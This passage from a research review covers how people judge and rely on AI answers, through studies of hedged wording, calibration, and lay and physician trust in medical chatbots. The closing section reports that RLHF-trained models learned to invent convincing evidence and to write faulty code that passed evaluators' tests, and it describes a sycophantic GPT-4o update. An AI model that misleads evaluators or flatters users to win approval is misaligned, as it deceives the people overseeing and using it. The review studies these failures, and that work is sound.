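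Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is only 40% likely to be right is little help to someone who must pick one of four options and has no better candidate. It would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or decline to answer.

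### How hedging affects reliance

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of hedged wording in a 2024 experiment. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), people relied less on a model when it was wrong if its answers began "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou asked speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese to imagine asking an AI difficult geography questions. Participants saw only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

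People relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. To estimate how often this would mislead them, the researchers gave language models a separate set of multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence. When GPT-4o used strong wording in English, it was wrong 11% of the time. Multiplying the two English rates gives a chance of about 7.5% that a person relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. For Japanese, the chance is 11.7%.

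Rathi and colleagues call this overreliance, but in English, people chose not to rely on a third of the strongly worded openings, and GPT-4o was right in 89% of the answers that began this way. Whether people relied too much depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with the effort of looking something up. The multiplication also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. Here they could hardly do otherwise, because they never saw the answers.

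The higher risk of relying on a wrong answer in Japanese comes more from GPT-4o's errors than from readers' reliance. Its error rate on strongly worded answers was 1.3 times as high in Japanese as in English, while people's reliance was 1.2 times as high. GPT-4o hedged in most of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, perhaps because they took the hedge as ordinary politeness rather than a warning.

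Earlier research cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements, with no expression of confidence, even more than on strongly worded ones. It also found that models seldom express confidence unless prompted to.

### Showing which part of an answer is uncertain

A chatbot's uncertainty can vary from one claim to the next within an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show people which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with the uncertainty of each claim, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the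 web.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Confidence in AI (out of 5) when right | Confidence in AI when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 47% | 4.20 | 2.80 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 56% | 3.91 | 3.09 |
| Claims and their relations | 82% | 51% | 3.72 | 3.15 |
| Single words | 88% | 58% | 4.14 | 3.18 |

None of the displays helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's final answers were correct 66% of the time without a display and between 62% and 65% with one, which was not a significant difference. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often overall, much as explanations did in earlier experiments.

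The diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5, but it also made them check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people shown no information about uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. People may have seen the diagram as a check in itself, as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees saw confidence labels.

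These results depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The researchers kept cases where GPT-4o mini was confident and wrong because current methods produce such cases. A display based on better estimates might have helped. The three displays also differed in their graphics and in the methods used to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only reason their results differed.

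In the experiment on factual claims and evidence described in the previous section, the AI's stated certainty also affected how confident participants were in their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that their confidence was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI expressed high rather than low certainty, but only about 0.14 points higher when the advice was correct rather than incorrect.

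### Whether models' wording matches their confidence

Hedging can only help if it is attached to the right claims. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 models' wording matched their confidence on ten sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a claim by generating 20 more answers to the same question and checking how many were consistent with the claim. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how decisively the original answer had worded the claim. Both measures ran from 0 to 1, and a claim's score was 1 minus the difference between them.

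The final score weights all levels of confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often sounded almost completely certain about claims that changed from one answer to the next. Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the instruction that worked best for each set of questions.

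More detailed instructions, which told the models to reflect on how sure they were, raised GPT-4o mini's score to 0.75 on one set. However, a model could also score 0.75 by hedging every claim to the same moderate degree, which wouldn't help readers find the doubtful ones. The score alone therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hedging doubtful claims more than others.

A model's own confidence can also fail to match its accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Together, the training and the chat format raised accuracy by about five percentage points but increased the average calibration error by 0.158. For the smaller of the two Llama 3.1 models, calibration error rose from 0.066 to 0.167.

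Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not solve this problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and an answer, with the answer presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models expressed more confidence in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining.

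The models in both studies were well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may match their wording to their confidence better, but higher accuracy alone would not ensure that. In tests by Liu and colleagues, more capable models did not consistently do this better than weaker ones.

### Wrong advice that raises confidence

In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments on film details, almost all of the AI's advice was wrong. In one of these experiments, 812 participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

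Without payments, people who had no AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and their confidence averaged 29.6. Those who could consult the AI answered 10% correctly, and their confidence averaged 75.9. Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones only slightly narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy among people with the AI. They were then right 17% of the time with an average confidence of 73.5, while people without the AI were right 33% of the time with an average confidence of 37.7.

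Besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI's advice seems to have led them to answer incorrectly on nearly two-thirds of the questions they would have got right on their own. People with access got 10% right. Since the groups were assigned at random, they would presumably have got about 28% right without the AI.

A confidence of 76 would have been reasonable if the AI had been right about three-quarters of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues used the model Step 3.5 Flash, but they also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiment shows how misplaced people's confidence can be when a generally plausible system fails, but it can't show how well they tell good advice from bad, because participants saw almost no good advice.

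In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn to doubt such a system over time. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. On the early questions, the AI adviser argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others.

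When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and an AI's record had no reliable effect on how often it persuaded them. Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start, and did so less only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. Outside an experiment, people often see such evidence late or never.

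Confidence in their own answers gives people some protection against wrong advice. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth made advisers more persuasive only when participants had been very confident in their first answer. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzle experiment, each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42%.

The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but participants were right only about half the time after seeing its answers. If the AI was about 76% accurate in the experiment too, they would have done better to follow it more often.

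### Learning from an overly cautious AI

People can also adopt an AI's general level of certainty. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The AI, an image classifier rather than a chatbot, was right about 94% of the time.

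Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction after each, and finally judged 180 with no help. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match the AI's accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

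Only the group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and their calibration error fell by 0.046. Their accuracy rose from about 70% to 74%, but the other groups improved by similar amounts. The researchers found no sign that the group had learned which cells were harder to classify. Its members had become less certain in general, which helped because they had been too certain at first.

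An AI that is right 94% of the time should usually sound very sure. But if a novice who is right 70% of the time adopts the AI's 94% confidence for her own answers, she is overconfident by 24 points. If the AI understates its confidence as 75% and she adopts that, she is overconfident by only 5 points. A single displayed confidence level therefore can't be the ideal guide to both the AI's accuracy and her own.

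The experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested people's confidence in their own judgements after they no longer had the AI's help, within a single session, so it doesn't show that a chatbot should understate its confidence to people who are deciding whether to use its answer. The paper cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI that displayed more extreme probabilities. The researchers recommend keeping a model's real confidence available and disclosing any adjustment made for teaching.

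### Whether people prefer calibrated answers

Better-calibrated wording may improve people's estimates of accuracy without making them prefer the answers. The only direct comparison in these studies is a small part of *MetaFaith*. Liu and colleagues had annotators compare answers written under their more elaborate instructions with answers from models told simply to express uncertainty. The annotators preferred the answers written under the more elaborate instructions 83% of the time, and they agreed closely with one another.

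This result suggests that people can favor well-placed hedges over badly placed ones. But both sets of answers came from models instructed to express uncertainty, so the comparison did not include the confident text that chatbots usually produce. The elaborate instructions may have improved the answers in other ways, such as making them more fluent. The researchers also matched wording to the model's internal confidence, so the preferred answers were not necessarily better calibrated to the truth.

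Other evidence is indirect and mixed. On Arena, hedged answers won slightly less often than equally accurate ones without hedging, and in *Fool Me, Fool Me* most people chose a known falsehood over an admission of ignorance. But in the medical question experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people's ratings of the system did not differ significantly with and without uncertainty displays, and comments on the bar and the diagram were largely positive. Each participant saw only one version, so they were not choosing between a hedged answer and a confident one.

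A better test would give people two versions of the same set of answers, one worded with constant confidence and the other hedged in proportion to how often such answers are wrong. People would need to compare many answers, because a single hedge can't be well or badly calibrated. They would also need to choose both before and after learning which answers were correct, since the benefit of a well-placed hedge may become clear only when people learn that the answer is wrong.

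## Patients and physicians judging medical answers

Most participants in the experiments on confidence knew little about the subject, so they may have missed errors that an expert would have caught. In one set of experiments, lay people trusted inaccurate medical answers nearly as much as accurate ones. Physicians using an AI assistant became more accurate overall, but they abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time when the assistant contradicted it.

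### Lay people reading accurate and inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each for *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). *NEJM AI* published the work in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where physicians answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". By these ratings, 56% of the AI answers were high-accuracy and 44% were low-accuracy. The experiments used 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by doctors. Each participant read ten of these 90, picked at random.

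In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They imagined being the patient and said what they would do next. All scores except validity are out of 5.

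| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Easy to understand | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness, and rated low-accuracy AI answers about the same as doctors' answers. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. They considered only 13% of the low-accuracy answers invalid. If the trust ratings roughly follow a bell curve, participants would rate a randomly chosen high-accuracy answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen low-accuracy one about 56% of the time, little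 better than the 50% expected by chance.

However, a low-accuracy answer was not necessarily wrong, since three physicians saying "maybe" and one saying "yes" was enough to put it in that group. Errors could also be hard for a lay reader to notice. One AI answer suggested that lung reduction surgery might improve subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube.

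The physicians who sorted the answers also knew that an AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to rate AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, and these physicians' ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers much lower. The two groups were different people, so some may just have been stricter, but the original physicians may have marked some answers down because an AI wrote them. If so, the participants who trusted those answers were less mistaken than they seem.

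The comparison with doctors is harder to interpret because participants may have preferred the AI answers for their clearer writing rather than their medical content. The doctors' answers were often hurried forum posts, one of which began "2 difficulties with: this question". Participants found them harder to understand than the AI answers, although the two sets did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula.

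In the third experiment, each of 100 people read that all their answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more with the "doctor" label than with either of the other labels. The label had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy answers, but with only about 33 people per label, the experiment was too small to establish that the label affects trust only in accurate answers.

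### Errors that lay people do notice

Lay people did much better in a later survey. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 15 chatbot answers to 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The answers covered chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child, and ten were accurate while five were not. Participants agreed that an answer was accurate 75% of the time when it was and 23% of the time when it was not. They trusted inaccurate answers 2 points less than accurate ones on a seven-point scale.

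The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI deliberately write wrong answers about everyday health problems, whereas GPT-3 made mistakes without being told to, on questions that people had asked a doctor. Denecke and Gabarron's participants also saw three answers about each problem, in a fixed order, and could go back and change earlier ratings, so a wrong answer may have stood out beside the right ones. Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were accurate themselves, without a clinician.

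Even here, 36% of participants agreed that the inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate. People who rated their own health literacy higher did not trust the chatbots significantly more or less, but the analysis did not test whether they were better at spotting errors.

### Two ways to measure physicians' reliance

A physician can compare the AI's answer with their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the two conflict. Their 46 participants were licensed physicians from 21 countries whose work included assessing skin conditions. Twenty had at least ten years of experience after residency.

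Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions on dermatology. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, an AI assistant built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, along with up to five passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The published totals make it possible to divide the 736 decisions by who was right before the physicians saw CORA's answer:

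| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

Two of these four groups show how well physicians used the advice. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong and CORA was right, so switching would help. The physicians switched in 110 of them. *Relative AI reliance*, the share of useful advice that people adopt, was therefore

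110 / 171 = 64.3%.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. *Relative self-reliance*, the share of harmful advice that people resist, was

31 / 48 = 64.6%.

Ideally, both measures would be 100%. A physician who accepted every AI answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignored the AI would score the reverse. The measures leave out decisions where the physician and the AI were both right or both wrong.

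Physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, although the paper's title emphasises false reliance. They rejected CORA's correct answer 61 times and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one from CORA 17 times. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Chanda and colleagues consider abandoning a correct answer the more dangerous error, but a wrong diagnosis does a patient the same harm however the physician arrived at it.

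Although accuracy improved overall, the share of physicians' answers that were correct fell from 52% to 34% on the questions that CORA got wrong. It rose from 73% to 90% on the questions that CORA got right. At these rates of switching, advice would raise accuracy as long as the AI was right in more than about 36% of the cases where only one of them, the AI or the physician, was right. CORA was right in 78% of those cases.

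Physicians also changed six correct answers to wrong ones even though CORA had given the same correct answers, perhaps by mistake or because the passages confused them. No group answered a second time without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. The study also excluded more than half of the original questions because CORA had not found enough evidence for them, so it may overstate how well such a system would do in a clinic.

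### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The physicians' ratings of the citations helped predict whether CORA's answer was right. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA's answer was right for 143 of the 154 questions (92.9%) where most of the physicians found at least one passage that supported it, and for 25 of the other 38 (65.8%).

Treating a lack of apparent support as a warning would therefore have flagged 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers, along with 25 of its 168 right ones. That is useful, but about two-thirds of the flagged answers were right, and the other 11 wrong answers looked well supported.

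The next table covers only the disagreements used for the two reliance measures, grouped by the individual physician's opinion of the passages.

| Physician's opinion of the passages | Switched when CORA was right | Switched when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who found no support for CORA's advice resisted nearly all of the wrong advice, but also rejected two-thirds of the right advice. Those who found support usually switched, 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians seem to have decided based on their judgement of the evidence, so they had little protection when they misjudged it.

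Researchers on SciArena also favoured answers whose citations supported the claims, and the physicians' results show how this sensible habit can mislead. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the physicians took passages about the right disease or drug as evidence that the answer was correct. Unlike people who never open a link, the physicians had to rate every passage, and software had highlighted the sentences relevant to the question, so a lack of checking can't explain their results.

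Another explanation is that CORA's answer convinced some physicians first, and they then read the passages more generously. They gave their ratings after seeing its answer, and nobody assigned good and bad citations at random. The figures for wrong advice are also imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a physician misread the source. Chanda and colleagues assume that no source can truly support a wrong answer, but a source could do so if a textbook is outdated or the answer key is mistaken.

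### What clinicians vote for

Exam questions have one correct option, but clinicians ask chatbots for many other kinds of help. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting site like Arena that is open only to clinicians. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes. Most were physicians, and 62% had at least five years of licensed experience. The site verified credentials only for US users.

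About a third of the questions asked for medical knowledge, and another third concerned treatment. The rest included requests to diagnose cases, explain illnesses to patients and write documents such as an appeal to an insurer. In many of these tasks, accuracy is only part of what makes an answer good.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranked first, winning 58% of its comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked above the company's o1 model, which spends longer reasoning before it answers. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, about 15% longer than the median of 3,804 for the others.

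After adjusting for the models and other features of style, Wu and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.631 for bold text. This means that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent should win 65% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists should win only 40% of the time. Length and the presence of citations had no significant effect, but there was too little data to rule out effects as large as those on some other voting sites. The coefficient for length was 0.118, close to SciArena's 0.141, though the units differ.

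Clinicians explained 153 of their votes in writing. About a third of these explanations mentioned depth and detail, a fifth mentioned accuracy, and a tenth mentioned references or current guidelines. Accuracy ranks second in the paper's results, after detail, but below clarity of presentation in its abstract. The categories overlap, since giving the right dose for a particular patient, for example, makes an answer both more detailed and more accurate.

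Some clinicians did catch errors. One noticed that a model had described a feature that was not in an image of brain tissue, and another that a reference did not exist. But only 10% of votes came with a comment, and people who had spotted an obvious mistake may have been more willing to write one. The proportions of comments in each category are also approximate, because GPT-4o mini did the sorting.

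Nobody checked the answers for correctness. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians may have preferred some answers that were persuasive but wrong. The votes show that clinicians consider accuracy when they notice that two answers differ in it, but they don't show how often clinicians notice. Users spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers, which leaves little time to look anything up.

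### The same answers, rated on different scales

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five licensed physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 answers. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro had each answered 30 questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum for medical questions, and the raters didn't know which model had written which answer. The physicians, most of them still in specialist training, rated medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other qualities. The lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how clearly the answer told them what to do. All the scores below are out of 5.

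| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness (lay people) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Clear steps to take (lay people) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding (lay people) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The models ranked in the same order on lay people's trust as on physicians' accuracy ratings, but the gap between first and last was only 0.15 points for trust, compared with 0.54 for accuracy. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay people hardly distinguished between the models. That is true of trust, but lay people saw large differences in how clearly the answers told them what to do. They also found the least accurate model's answers the easiest to understand.

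The order of three models is weak evidence of whether people can judge a single answer. Among Gemini's 30 answers, lay people tended to place more trust in those that physicians considered more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT.

Disagreement among raters limits how high these correlations can be. The average ratings had a reliability of about 0.5 in both groups, where 1 would mean no random variation between raters. If that figure applies to each scale, two panels with the same underlying opinions would show a correlation of only about 0.5. Gemini's correlation is therefore close to the maximum, while ChatGPT's suggests almost no agreement. With 30 answers per model and 45 correlations in the paper, some of the differences could be due to chance.

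These ratings also cannot show which group judged accuracy better, because only the physicians rated accuracy and only the lay people rated trustworthiness. A lay reader might trust an answer because it advises seeing a doctor, even if it gets a detail wrong. The only measure of accuracy was the physicians' opinion, so the study can show whether lay people agree with physicians but not whether the physicians were right.

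### What medical training changes

Two experiments on skin conditions come closest to a direct comparison. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, who made diagnoses with help from an AI that could explain its suggestions. Explanations written by a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced physicians benefited in both cases.

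*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), reports that lay people improved by about 13% when the AI was right. It also reports that the influence of explanations falls sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

Training therefore seems to help mainly by giving people an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. The physicians who used CORA had their own answers but still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones. They may have resisted wrong answers less than the experienced physicians in the skin experiments did because CORA's wrong answers came with passages from medical texts. Both studies included few physicians, and they measured resistance differently.

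Some influences affected both trained and untrained people. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion first. Chanda and colleagues always had the physicians answer first, so physicians who open an assistant before making up their minds might resist bad advice less than 64.6% of the time. Clinicians on MedArena also favoured bold text, as voters on public sites do. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which reviews earlier clinical studies, reports that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

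None of these studies collected the same ratings and decisions from lay people and physicians on the same written answers, with correctness established independently. Xu and colleagues come closest, but they measured people's diagnoses with AI help, not which answers people preferred or trusted. A physician might prefer the same polished wrong answer as a patient and still refuse to act on it. To find out, researchers would have to measure preference, trust and reliance in both groups, and vary citations independently of correctness.

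## What happens when models are trained on human approval

The physicians using CORA and the voters on Arena judged answers that models had already written. Developers also use such judgements to train models, which changes the answers, so a feature that used to accompany accuracy can stop doing so. For example, a precise statistic may be a fair sign that an answer is accurate, but if people prefer answers with statistics, a model trained on their judgements can learn to make statistics up.

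### The four steps of RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers from people or other models.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each system.
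4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

People take no part in the last step, because rating every new answer would cost too much. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people can see the answers are bad when a language model exploits only the reward model's mistakes. The problem is harder to catch when the model exploits people's own mistakes, because the developers who spot-check the answers can make the same ones.

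### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Some developers replace the last step with a simpler one. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and they keep the one with the highest score.

Suppose a model usually gives a short, correct answer, but one time in five it writes an answer three times as long with a minor error. On the Arena estimates, voters would pick the longer answer 52% of the time, so a reward model that copied them exactly would score it slightly higher. The selected answer is then the flawed one whenever at least one of the N answers is flawed:

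$$P(\text{flawed answer})=1-0.8^N$$

If one answer in five is of the kind voters slightly prefer, picking the highest-scoring answer yields that kind 20% of the time from one answer, 59% from four and 97% from 16. This happens even though the voters were almost indifferent, because picking the top score ignores the size of the gap. Random votes from people with no real opinion would narrow the gap but not reverse it. Real reward models would match these figures less closely because they give different scores to answers of the same kind.

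Reinforcement learning shifts a model more gradually. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for its ideal result:

$$\pi_\beta(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. The longer answer scores 0.10 higher, which multiplies its odds by e^(0.1β). The model would give it about 40% of the time with β = 10, and 83% with β = 30.

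Favoring higher-scoring answers improves accuracy when the correct answers score higher. Shapira and colleagues measured how often this is the case when a user states a false belief. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

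Training on such scores could therefore make a model more truthful on most of these prompts and less truthful on the rest. The exact share is uncertain because the model had instructions to agree or disagree, and answers it wrote without those instructions might score differently.

### Early evidence from human ratings

Researchers have found problems with the ratings themselves. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

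Part of this difference may be noise, since people agreed less about which texts contained factual errors than about which were refusals. The people rating quality may also have missed errors that the other group noticed. But a reward model learns only from the scores, so it doesn't learn to penalize errors that raters either miss or don't mind.

Hosking and colleagues then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of a sample. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but this may be partly because better texts seemed more assertive.

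The paper offers only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with large amounts of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings, but it also differed from them in many other ways.

### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured the effect of training directly by having people judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

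For the reading questions, the researchers trained one reward model on Arena votes and another on people's judgements of arguments about such questions. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| | Reading, Arena votes | Reading, judgements of arguments | Programming |
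|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With one of the reward models, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent about as long on the answers as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

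A later critique found serious problems with the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they had little basis for recognising correct arguments, though they could still reward persuasive ones.

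Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model. With the original setup, the reward rose but accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text.

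The researchers did not repeat the human evaluations or the training with the other reward model. In the programming experiment, the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies shorten texts because they lack computing power, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. But their paper presented the setup as standard practice and mentioned neither choice.

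Evaluators did misjudge the trained models more often, which the critique doesn't dispute. But the experiment shows what approval training can do when the reward can't detect correctness, not how often ordinary training has this effect. Some real votes are cast under nearly the same condition, such as when people judge answers about the date of the Gaokao without knowing it themselves. In the corrected setup, where the reward model could compare an answer with its source, training on a reward derived from votes made the model much more accurate.

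### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

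OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. The account includes no test of the new reward by itself, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings.

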